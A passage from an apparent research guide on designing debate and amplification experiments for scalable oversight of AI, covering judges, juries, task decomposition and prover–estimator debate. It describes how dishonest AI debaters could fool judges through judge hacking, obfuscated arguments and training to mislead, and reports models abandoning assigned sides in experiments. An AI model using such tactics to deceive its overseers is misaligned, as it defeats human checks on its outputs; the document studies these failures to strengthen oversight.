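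| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

The two halves were the same size, so the true-belief figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini can be calculated from the other two columns. After reading both sides, GPT-5.2 judges with a true belief became 13 points more accurate, and those with a false belief became 11 points less accurate. Each half had moved closer to its assigned belief, but the overall change was only 1 point, which could be mistaken for the judge ignoring the debates. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both halves, so not all AI judges respond this way.

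Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those with a false one. The overall average changed only from 51.5% to 48%, so it would have hidden both changes too.

It is unclear whether these prompted beliefs resemble human ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true claim 85% of the time when it had no assigned belief, so it probably knew most of the correct answers it rejected when playing a mistaken person. A person who is actually mistaken doesn't have that knowledge. The prompt also told the model to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if it met strong reasons. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a judge that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction. An experimenter could test this by ending the role-play before the final answer. If accuracy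 immediately returned to about 85%, the model had mostly been following an instruction rather than holding a belief.

The results without assigned beliefs avoid this problem, but most of those judges had little room to improve. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the five commercial models finished between 79% and 96%, well above any human group, although the title could suggest that the models judged worse than the people did. These models gained little from the debates, but they could already answer most of the questions, so their results are poor evidence about a judge who doesn't know the answer. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, failed most clearly. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% because the debates led it to abandon correct answers.

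Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges, and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Models prompted to imitate particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for models with no persona. The higher accuracy is useful if the company wants to use the model as a judge, but as predictors, the persona judges would have overestimated human accuracy by about 8 points. The models with no persona would have predicted it almost exactly. Even then, we can't infer much from their similar accuracy about whether people and models would fail on the same debates, because two judges who are each wrong on 30 claims out of 100 could share all 30 mistakes or none.

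### Juries and errors that voting cannot remove

Random mistakes are less of a problem than systematic ones because an experimenter can average them out with more verdicts. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, an earlier post from the UK institute, explains why debate may be vulnerable to systematic mistakes. A recursive debate explores only part of a large tree of subquestions, and people answer only the questions at the ends of the branches. The result depends on people correctly answering whichever of these questions the debaters reach.

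*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting such errors, and that a diverse jury might reduce the danger. Carro and colleagues summarise this argument and add that the paper treats a judge's worst case as more important than the average.

In Alice and Bob's debate about the number of primes below a million, suppose the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) and is right about every other number. Alice overstates the count by one, and each time the range is halved, she assigns the extra prime to the half that contains 91. Bob correctly challenges that half every time, so the debate ends at 91, where the judge sides with Alice. The judge's one false belief is enough for Alice to win because she can choose where her false claim ends up.

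A jury helps if its judges make different mistakes. If one judge is wrong only about 91, another only about 119 and a third only about 133, the majority is right about all three numbers. But if most judges share a mistake, adding more judges makes the majority more likely to make it. A majority of three independent judges, each right with probability *p*, is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). When *p* is 70%, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. When *p* is 40%, the figures are 35% and 29%.

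AI jurors tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made up of a single model, for small Qwen3 models on one benchmark. At a correlation of 0.95, seven votes carry about as much information as one independent vote. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent jurors would have. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated the wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases where another judging model, Jev, was confidently wrong.

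The human juries in Carro and colleagues' study did better. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest score of any human protocol. The researchers formed these juries by regrouping verdicts from people who had already read a debate, so the gain is not separate evidence that debate works. Voting also enlarges a gain that starts below 50% and ends above it. Individual accuracy in those conditions rose from about 47% to 61%. Independent juries of three would have turned that into a rise from 46% to 66%, close to the observed results. Voting improves the final verdict, but an experimenter shouldn't compare a jury's before-and-after gain with a single judge's.

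Discussion did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring the judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority gave way much more often than those in the majority, and a lone judge assigned a true belief gave way more often than one assigned a false belief.

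Panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. This supports the case for diverse juries, but the diverse judges also had different personas, so either the mix of models or the personas could explain the improvement. All of these debates used fixed claims. An experiment testing Voudouris and colleagues' argument about judge hacking would need debaters who can search for claims on which the jurors agree and are wrong.

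### Giving both kinds of judge the same items

To tell whether a failure is specific to human or model judges, the experimenter needs both to judge the same debates under the same conditions. How she selects those debates also matters. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks, such as unnecessary jargon, influence people who judge debates about detective stories. They first showed each manipulated debate to six AI models, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the trick and none moved away. The 369 people who then judged the debates moved towards the side using the trick by 8.6 points on average, with an interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

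The result suggests that tricks which sway models can also sway people. It cannot show which kind of judge is easier to sway, because the researchers selected debates that had worked on models. That selection would also have removed any trick that works only on people.

Speaking order needs the same care. Liu and colleagues' participants were right 63% of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories used only one order, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by producing every debate in both orders.

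Programs with newly planted faults would make a suitable shared set for the payments company. No model could have seen the answers in training, and the company could check that both reviewers and model judges start well below 100% accuracy. It would save the debate transcripts, show the same ones to both kinds of judge in both orders, and record every verdict before and after the debate. Some judges of each kind would answer twice without a debate. Neither kind should help choose the items, since that could favour one of them.

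| People | Models | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | No gain | The model judge, for example its training or instructions |
| No gain | Gain | The human judge, for example time, attention or prior beliefs |
| No gain | No gain | What they share: the debaters, the programs or the protocol |

Before using the first two rows, the experimenter should test whether the gains differ between human and model judges, since similar effects can produce one significant result and one null result. The third row is only a starting point, because people and models can both fail for different reasons. For instance, Recchia and colleagues traced some human errors to confirmation bias, which a model judge may not share.

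Comparing the two judges' errors debate by debate helps to show whether the errors come from the transcripts or from the judges. Suppose the model judge changes from right to wrong on 20 of 100 programs, and the typical human reviewer does so on 10. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, they would share about 2 programs. If they share 8, those transcripts probably mislead any reader, and the company should examine what the dishonest debater wrote. If they share only 1 or 2, the errors probably come from the judges, and better arguments for one kind of judge may not help the other.

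## Finding which tasks resist decomposition

An amplification experiment can fail at three stages. The main question may be split badly, so that even true answers to the subquestions would not settle it. The answers to the subquestions may be wrong. Or whoever combines the answers may draw the wrong conclusion from them.

All three faults can occur when the payments reviewer asks which functions receive a card number and write to disk. The split is bad because these subquestions miss a bug that arises only when two functions interact. A subanswer is wrong if a copy of the model overlooks a call that writes to disk. Recombination fails if a copy reports the call but she misses it among 200 replies. In each case she approves a program with a bug, so her accuracy can't show which stage failed.

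### Replacing one stage at a time

The experimenter can find the stage at fault by replacing stages with ground truth or an expert's work and measuring how much accuracy recovers. The table gives invented results for the payments company, with the same programs in every row.

| Who splits the question | Who answers the subquestions | Who combines the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | Model | 64% |
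| Model | Answer key | Model | 82% |
| Model | Answer key | Expert | 88% |
| Expert | Answer key | Expert | 99% |
| Expert | Model | Model | 84% |

The first four rows show that correct subanswers recover 18 points, better recombination another 6, and a better split another 11. The expert who combines the subanswers must see only them and the subquestions. If she could open the program, she would judge it directly, and the third row would no longer measure what the split left out.

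The last row shows why the order of replacement matters. Replacing only the model's split with the expert's recovers 20 points, more than correct subanswers did. The expert asks questions that the model can answer, so part of the loss that seemed to come from wrong subanswers came from the model's choice of questions. Based on the first four rows alone, the company would have trained its model to answer subquestions more accurately, although it could have gained slightly more by training the model to choose better ones.

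Replacing the model with an expert at one stage can also produce no gain because two stages are failing. If the model's answers are bad and the combining stage doesn't use them, correcting the answers changes nothing. The experimenter can detect this by starting with experts at every stage and switching one stage at a time back to the model. With three stages, each done by either the model or an expert, there are eight possible versions.

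The answer key takes more work to produce here than in a debate experiment. The company planted the faults, so it knows the answer to the main question, but the model can generate any subquestion, and someone has to work out the correct answer to each one. Some subquestions, such as "Is this function well designed?", have no clear answer, which is a sign that the task was split badly.

### How small errors add up

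Suppose a question splits into three parts, each part into three more, and each of those into three again, which gives 27 subquestions at the bottom. If a model answers each one correctly 98% of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, all 27 answers are right 0.98²⁷ = 58% of the time. In a debate about the same question, the opponent picks one of the three parts at each level, so the judge makes only three judgements. If each is right 98% of the time, all three are right 0.98³ = 94% of the time.

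Both figures assume that errors are independent, so that a mistake on one subquestion doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. Real errors may cluster. Without the assumption, the share of questions with 27 right subanswers could be as low as 46%, if no two mistakes fell on the same question, or as high as 98%, if the mistakes always fell on the same questions.

Accuracy well below 58% therefore suggests a problem with how the task was split or how the subanswers were recombined. Below 46%, subanswer errors cannot be the whole explanation, however they are distributed. Accuracy above 58% is unsurprising, because some wrong subanswers do not affect the final answer.

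This reasoning works only if the 98% holds for the subquestions that arise in the tree. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a low error rate on separate steps does not limit the error on the whole task, because the whole task can lead a model into situations the separate steps never covered. The experimenter should therefore grade a sample of subanswers from the experiment itself, not from a separate test.

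Each subquestion also needs its own copy of the model. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) took tasks that models had solved in all three attempts and asked for several of them in one response. Accuracy fell on every dataset except two, whose tasks need little reasoning. The length limit did not explain the drop, since fewer than 1% of responses reached it in most datasets.

Repetition can correct some errors. If three copies answer each subquestion and the majority decides, each subanswer is right 99.9% of the time and all 27 are right 97% of the time. This again assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes.

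The 94% for debate depends on the opponent as well as the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a judge may need to read. Suppose Alice claims a result for a calculation with about a million simple logical steps. She writes down the outcome of every step, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit pointer, then Alice's values for that step and its two inputs, which makes 23 bits in total. The proof assumes that Bob can always find the error. If one answer in the tree of 27 subquestions were false, a Bob who guessed at each level would reach it in one debate out of 27 on average.

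### Ought's film reviews

The research organisation Ought ran some of the most detailed human experiments on decomposition. In its early work on what it called factored cognition, people split up a task and solved the parts. Ought discussed goals as hard as having people with little time solve the most difficult exercise in a textbook they had not read. Success would have been strong evidence for amplification, but failure would have been weak evidence against it, because it could have had many causes.

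In 2019 Ought moved to factored evaluation, in which people each check part of an expert's work. In the experiment that Ought (2020) describes, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step and estimated, for instance, how likely a subclaim was given its quotations, or how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

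Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full argument, the procedure accepted 1 of 25 false claims (a 4% false positive rate) and rejected 14 of 24 true ones (a 58% false negative rate), for an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose the passing mark after seeing the data, and accuracy fell to 59% or 55% under two other reasonable rules for combining the judgements. Requiring every step to pass also makes false negatives likely. If judges pass each sound step 90% of the time, independently, a true claim with four steps passes only 66% of the time.

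Ought's error analysis is more useful than the accuracy figure. Using one of the less favourable rules, the team read every argument that had produced a wrong verdict (9 false positives and 12 false negatives) and counted the causes, allowing more than one per argument.

- In 8 of the 9 false positives, judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing, and in 8 a single step was too complex.
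- In 6 of the 12 false negatives, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small set of subclaims and quotations.
- In 3 of the false positives and 5 of the false negatives, the truth of the claim itself was doubtful.

The last cause, a wrong answer key, lies outside all three stages. It may explain 8 of the 21 errors, and a better split or judge could not have fixed it. An experimenter should check the key before replacing anything else, for example by having a second expert answer the same questions.

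One false positive was the claim that a group in a film were high-school activists. The quotations described them as "kids" and "brats", which made the claim look more likely than not. The full review showed that the writer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered across the text, and no short quotation could convey it. Because the split removed this context, even a perfect judge of that step could have accepted the claim.

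Another claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges did not notice that the subclaims failed to establish the main claim, which is an error in recombination. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation stated what was missing.

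Ought also recorded how likely the expert thought each subclaim was. Replacing the participants' judgements with these figures would show how many of the 21 verdicts change, and so how much of the loss came from wrong subanswers.

### Tests with language models

Recent tests with language models have mostly isolated one stage. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) examines questions that need two facts in sequence. Models sometimes answered both subquestions correctly but still got the whole question wrong, at rates of up to 18%, so the loss was in recombination. The experimenters also supplied the correct subquestions and treated the resulting score as an upper bound, since nobody would supply them in real use.

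*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compared direct answers from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with answers reached in steps, and found that wrong subanswers were the larger problem. About 67% of the disagreements came from gaps in the model's knowledge, which splitting a question cannot fill. Splitting could also introduce errors. Gemini correctly named the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park when asked directly, but got it wrong when it worked in steps.

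*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) comes closest to separating all three faults. It attributes the accuracy lost on long texts to task noise, which comes from dividing the task at all; model noise, which is the model's own error and grows with the length of the text; and aggregator noise, which comes from combining the results. Dividing a text can therefore improve accuracy even if the split loses some information, provided that the shorter passages reduce the model's errors by more than that loss.

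A task that still needs a strong model after being split up has probably not been broken into easy parts. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) split up five tasks and tested models of very different sizes on them. Scores were nearly the same across models on four of the tasks. On the fifth, naming a shape from a description of its features, the smallest model scored 67%, a model with 14 billion parameters 89%, and two of Anthropic's largest models 100%. These scores would fit a test of only nine shapes, in which each shape counts for about 11 percentage points, so confirming the trend would take a larger test.

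The choice of baseline matters for amplification too. In *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), decomposition showed a large gain on school mathematics problems only when compared with direct answering. A model that answered directly scored 33%, and one that planned subtasks and carried them out separately scored 92%. A model that reasoned step by step in a single reply scored 93%, using about a sixth as much text as the one that planned subtasks.

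### Obfuscated arguments

The most productive failure in this field came from debates about physics problems with human debaters and human judges, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020). Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop each one. When debaters evaded questions, the team made them state a fixed list of claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. When debaters used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them, the team let opponents question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the point where the word was used. Because some judges were careless, the team required judges to pass a test of critical reasoning. Judges also had to have gotten at least one easy physics problem wrong.

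After these repairs, one failure remained, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks another claim, A, that nobody present can settle, and argues that A is true and that if A is true then F is true. One of these two steps must be false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Bob knows that F is false, but he cannot say which step to attack. Alice can then defend each step the same way. After ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false.

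An honest argument may also have 1,024 steps, all true. A judge who checks a few steps at random will almost certainly find only true ones in either argument. To have a 95% chance of finding the false step, she would have to check 973 steps. Bob can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent of a true argument can say the same.

The earlier debate about prime numbers worked because Bob could count the primes in each half and see which figure was false. Suppose Alice now claims that a very large number is prime. Bob can run a fast test that shows it has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Alice says there is no factor in the lower part of the range of possible factors and none in the upper part, and Bob does not know which statement to challenge.

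This failure was more informative than an ordinary null result because the team had already removed the most obvious alternative explanations, such as careless judges and ambiguous wording. The team also published argument trees from particular physics problems and a method for building more, so others could study the problem without repeating the experiment. However, the trees are only examples and don't measure how often dishonest debaters win. The team also hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the errors, so a more skilled opponent might have found some of them.

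Amplification has an equivalent problem. In the discussion below *Debate update*, the team describes decompositions that include questions the model does not know how to answer. In the substitution table, such a decomposition would look like a fault in the subanswers, because substituting answers from the answer key would fix it. Replacing the decomposition instead would show whether someone else could have asked questions the model can answer.

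### Prover–estimator debate

A named problem gave theorists something definite to solve. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. Bob no longer has to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
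2. Alice splits the question into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim and repeats steps 2 and 3, until it reaches a claim that a person can judge.

Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses the same amount if she names the wrong direction. In the middle of a debate, the protocol measures Bob's error by comparing his probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its parts imply. At the end, it uses the human verdict instead. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest Alice can recover what she lost while Bob was lying.

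Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice cannot gain an advantage, because his probabilities are right on average and she doesn't know which subclaim he rated too high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities this good with not much more computation than Alice uses. However, the computation he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

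However, Bob can defeat some honest arguments in the same way, by doubting every step a little. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each individual subanswer has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong. When ρ is small, a few wrong subanswers have little effect on the combined answer.

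Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. The drug loses its majority if a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all studies, are wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the majority is lost every time, so ρ is 4. A long argument in which all *q* steps must be true is much more fragile. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has only a 1/*q* chance of being wrong, but the argument fails every time, so ρ is *q*.

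If Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and has a stable split, she can win honestly. If she lies, Bob can keep her reward low on average whether or not her split is stable. The theory therefore predicts that on tasks with only unstable splits, the protocol will reject right answers but not accept wrong ones.

The definition of stability has changed. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which Chen, Li and Xun found and helped correct by July 2026. Experiments based on the first version should be checked against the new definition.

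### What no black-box protocol can avoid

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states her subclaims and the answer to each. If Bob shows that her split is too sensitive to error, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues there. If Alice is lying, Bob lands on a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, so over *d* levels he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*.

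If an argument has three levels and each claim rests on a majority of 99 papers, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Alice says two-thirds of the papers support each claim, ρ is about 4, so one debate has about a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and about 190 debates have a 95% chance.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it makes only black-box queries to human judgement, where the debaters can learn what a person would say only by asking. For the tree of 27 subquestions, where every answer must be right, ρ is 3 at each of the three levels, so ρ*ᵈ* is 27. If the bottom claims are all distinct, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 × 27 = 24.3 queries, so it must query at least 25 of the 27 claims.

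The 94% for a debate with three judgements is consistent with this result because it was calculated for an opponent who already knew where the fault was, while the new result is about how many questions he would have to ask to find it. In practice, a model trained on human judgements can often predict them without asking. Li and colleagues leave open whether protocols could get past the limit by using such knowledge or the opponent's own problem-solving ability.

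How to interpret a null result depends on whether the task has a known stable split. If it does and the protocol still fails, the experimenter should suspect the models or the judge. If every known split is unstable, she should have expected the failure.

### Estimating stability

An experimenter can estimate ρ by changing subanswers on purpose. She starts with correct subanswers, alters some of them, and asks the combiner for the final answer each time. Then:

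estimated ρ = (share of runs in which the final answer changes) / (largest share of runs in which any one subanswer was changed)

Suppose she alters one of three subanswers in 30% of runs, choosing each in 10% of runs. If the final answer changes every time, the estimate is 30/10 = 3. Now suppose that altering one subanswer never changes the final answer, but altering any two always does. She can then alter each of the three pairs in 10% of runs. Each subanswer changes in 20% of runs and the final answer in 30%, so the estimate is 30/20 = 1.5.

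With three subquestions at each split, there are only eight possible sets of yes-or-no answers, so she can try them all. The tree of 27 subquestions has 13 points where someone combines three answers, so trying all eight sets at each point takes 104 runs per program. She should also repeat some runs with nothing altered, to measure how often results change by chance.

Larger splits have too many combinations to test them all, and testing random changes will make an argument look more stable than it is. In the example with 99 papers, altering each supporting paper with 5% probability would almost never overturn the majority, although the true ρ is about 4. The experimenter should also search for the smallest sets of changes that reverse the result. If the rule for combining answers is explicit, as with a majority vote, she can calculate ρ directly with Li and colleagues' linear program.

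### Four assumptions that failed together

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover–estimator debate on questions from QuALITY, the reading comprehension test used in the early debate experiments. The prover and estimator both began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match its probabilities to those verdicts, and trained the prover with reinforcement learning.

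Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. Guan and Hou list four assumptions of the theory and how each one broke down:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Its errors varied widely and did not shrink consistently |
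| Splits are stable | Subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support |
| The prover finds its best strategy | It hardly changed during training |
| Verdicts on final claims are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

This table is more useful than a bare null result, but it does not identify the cause. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because the incentives that work in theory do not lead to strategies that training can find. But any of the four breakdowns could have produced the others. For example, if the subclaims are incoherent, nobody can judge them reliably, so neither model receives a useful training reward.

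Too little training is another possible cause. The main experiment ran for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover every fifth round, so the prover had about 20 updates. A model that has barely changed from its starting point doesn't test whether the incentives work. It also cannot have learned to exploit the estimator, although the paper's abstract lists that as one of the outcomes. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their models were small, their debates were shallow and their measurements could not detect obfuscation. The experiment therefore provides evidence about training small models in this way, but almost none about whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments.

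Their plan for further work would separate the causes by fixing one part of the system at each step before the next step depends on it, much like the replacements in the substitution table. They would first use final claims that a program can check, then select coherent splits before any training, then train the estimator alone, and then train both models together. Tests with deliberately hidden flaws would come last.

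### What to publish

Amplification studies usually report one accuracy per task. A table showing the stage at which each type of task lost accuracy would let later researchers distinguish tasks that resist decomposition from those that failed only because the models were weak. The existing evidence fills a few rows, and the last column gives an experiment that would test each entry.

| Task type | Where the evidence places the loss | Replacement that would test it |
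|---|---|---|
| Claims about film reviews | All three stages, and the answer key | The experts' own judgements of the subclaims |
| Two-step questions across languages | Recombination | An expert combines the model's subanswers |
| Factual questions answered in steps | Subanswers | True answers to each step |
| Naming shapes from their features | Split | Subquestions written by an expert |
| Physics problems debated by people | Split | An honest split designed to make errors easy to find |

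Each row should give the accuracy after each replacement with its confidence interval, the number of subquestions, the estimated ρ, and the share of questions on which experts disputed the answer key. The table should also include tasks on which decomposition worked, since a stage that fails on one task may be harmless on another.

An entry that attributes a failure to how the task was split needs the most caution. In the theory of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest prover needs only one stable split, however many unstable ones exist. A team that tried one split has shown only that this split failed. Teams should report how many splits they tried and who wrote them, and publish the subquestions so that others can look for a better split.

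## Measuring what a dishonest debater gains

A dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find, or with an ordinary lie, just by being more persuasive. An experimenter can test debate's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, by measuring the share of debates the honest side wins when both sides are equally skilled.

The simplest way to equalize the sides is to have a model debate a copy of itself. The honest side's win rate then equals the judge's accuracy, which was 76% with the AI judge in the main test by Khan and colleagues. At 50%, the honest side would have no advantage, and below 50%, the dishonest side would win more often.

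For debaters of different skill, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 200-point lead about 76%. They gave each debater one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the incorrect one. The gap between the two ratings shows what the truth is worth to that debater. If the truth is worth *A* points and the dishonest debater is *d* points more skilled than the honest one, then:

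honest win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *A*)/400))

At equal skill, *d* is zero, and a win rate of 76% implies that *A* is about 200. A liar with a 200-point lead in skill would then win half the time. This version of the formula assumes that the truth is worth the same number of points at every skill level, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

### More skill, more turns and better models

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models. Some debaters wrote several drafts and submitted the most persuasive, and others revised their drafts after a critique. The more skilled debaters had a larger gap between their two ratings. When debaters argued against copies of themselves, the judge was more accurate if the debaters were more skilled. Extra skill on both sides therefore helped the honest side more. The choice of model mattered more than either drafting method.

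This result may depend on the task. When debaters argue about a story and their quotations are verified, skill can help an honest debater find the decisive passage, but it can't help a dishonest one invent a quotation. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested many more kinds of task and also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by a smaller amount.

Longer debates can help the dishonest debater if the judge is weak. When Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, accuracy fell clearly after the second round with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge but stayed high with GPT-4-Turbo. An experimenter who tests longer debates with only one judge could therefore conclude that they reduce accuracy or that they don't, depending on the judge.

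An advantage from speaking order can also be mistaken for skill. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran some debates in which the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument. The judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. If the honest side always speaks second, its win rate will be too high. Having both sides write at the same time avoids this.

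Ratings also depend on the judge. Khan and colleagues found that strong judges spread the same debaters over a wider range of ratings than weak judges did, so a 100-point lead with one judge isn't comparable to a 100-point lead with another.

### Three ways of producing dishonesty

Most experiments assign one debater the wrong answer, so the experimenter always knows which side is false and can have each model argue both sides of every question. But as Carro and colleagues point out in their 2025 study, a debater who believes the false answer can defend it without lying, and perhaps as well as its opponent defends the truth.

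The experimenter can separate the two cases by asking the debater for its own answer before assigning it a side. Carro and colleagues did this for 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, asking four models each question five times and then again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer after the rewording, which left 145. When a question has a correct answer, the same check identifies the debates in which the debater knew it was defending a falsehood, which are the only debates that test whether lying is hard.

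Assigning sides also doesn't show whether a model would lie if it had a choice. Kenton and colleagues let one debater choose which answer to defend, and Elasky and colleagues let both choose. Giving debaters this choice makes the debates more like ordinary use. But as with open consultancy, most of the false answers are then honest mistakes, and a judge who catches these may still miss a deliberate lie.

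Letting a model choose which side to defend can show whether it picks the side more likely to win. Carro and colleagues described to each model a judge whose character conflicted with the model's own view, then asked it to choose a side. The models often switched from their own view to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched without a description of the judge. A debater trying to win may therefore choose its answer to suit the judge rather than the evidence.

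The third method is to train a debater with a reward for misleading the judge, and possibly to instruct it to mislead as well. This comes closest to the danger that debate is meant to guard against, because training selects for lies that work. However, the lies may work only on the judge used in training, and a model that learned to deceive for some other reason may behave differently. If training fails, the debater will lie poorly and debate will look safer than it is.

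### Models that argue falsehoods badly

A model trained to be honest and helpful may argue a false side weakly or concede. The honest side then wins more often, even though the judge is no better at resisting lies.

This happened in a small experiment by Mester, *Arguing for the Truth?*, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 50 questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge. In several debates on mathematics and physics, debaters changed their answer partway through or admitted that their assigned answer was wrong. Some suggested working with the opponent to find the right answer. One wrote that "it would be unethical to argue for an incorrect answer."

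Mester also compared how often each model won when defending correct and incorrect answers. The largest difference was 19 percentage points, for Gemini on the academic questions, which included mathematics and physics. The smallest was 0.3 points, for Claude on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Mester suggests that telling the models to act as experts in each academic subject made them rely more on facts. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that the apparent advantage of honesty was larger where models defending incorrect answers were giving up. With only 25 questions of each kind, chance could also have produced much of the difference.

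Khan and colleagues noticed the same problem and called it a self-defeating bias. They reduced it by choosing the most plausible wrong answer to each question and revising the debaters' instructions. In their 2026 study with human judges, Carro and colleagues instead told debaters that they could not concede or abandon their side. An instruction like this may help, but the experimenter still has to measure whether the debaters followed it.

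Suppose the honest side won 68 of 100 debates at the payments company, but 20 of those wins came from the dishonest debater conceding. The honest side won 48 of the other 80, or 60%. Leaving out the conceded debates also skews the result, because debaters probably concede when the falsehood is hardest to defend. If the dishonest debater had argued to the end in all 100 debates, the honest side would have won between 48 and 68 of them, depending on the outcomes of the 20 it conceded. The company should report this range along with the 68% and 60% figures.

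Effort is harder to measure than concession. Three checks would help:

- Compare the length of the true and false arguments, the evidence they cite and how often they answer the opponent. A liar who writes less and cites less may not be trying.
- Ask a skilled person or a stronger model to write the best case for the false answer. If judges accept this case much more often than the debater's own, the debater was not lying as well as possible.
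- Have the dishonest side alone pick the best of several drafts. If its win rate jumps, its usual arguments were well below its ability.

Khan and colleagues' consultancy results give some reason to expect such a jump. Selecting the most persuasive of several drafts helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones. In debates, however, the same selection increased the honest side's advantage, so the models' weakness at defending incorrect answers is unlikely to be the only reason the honest side won.

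The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues also included a check of whether models were trying when they argued against their own views. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that a single model had written for and against its own view. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant, which suggests that the models were trying. Yet models won more debates when they argued for what they believed.

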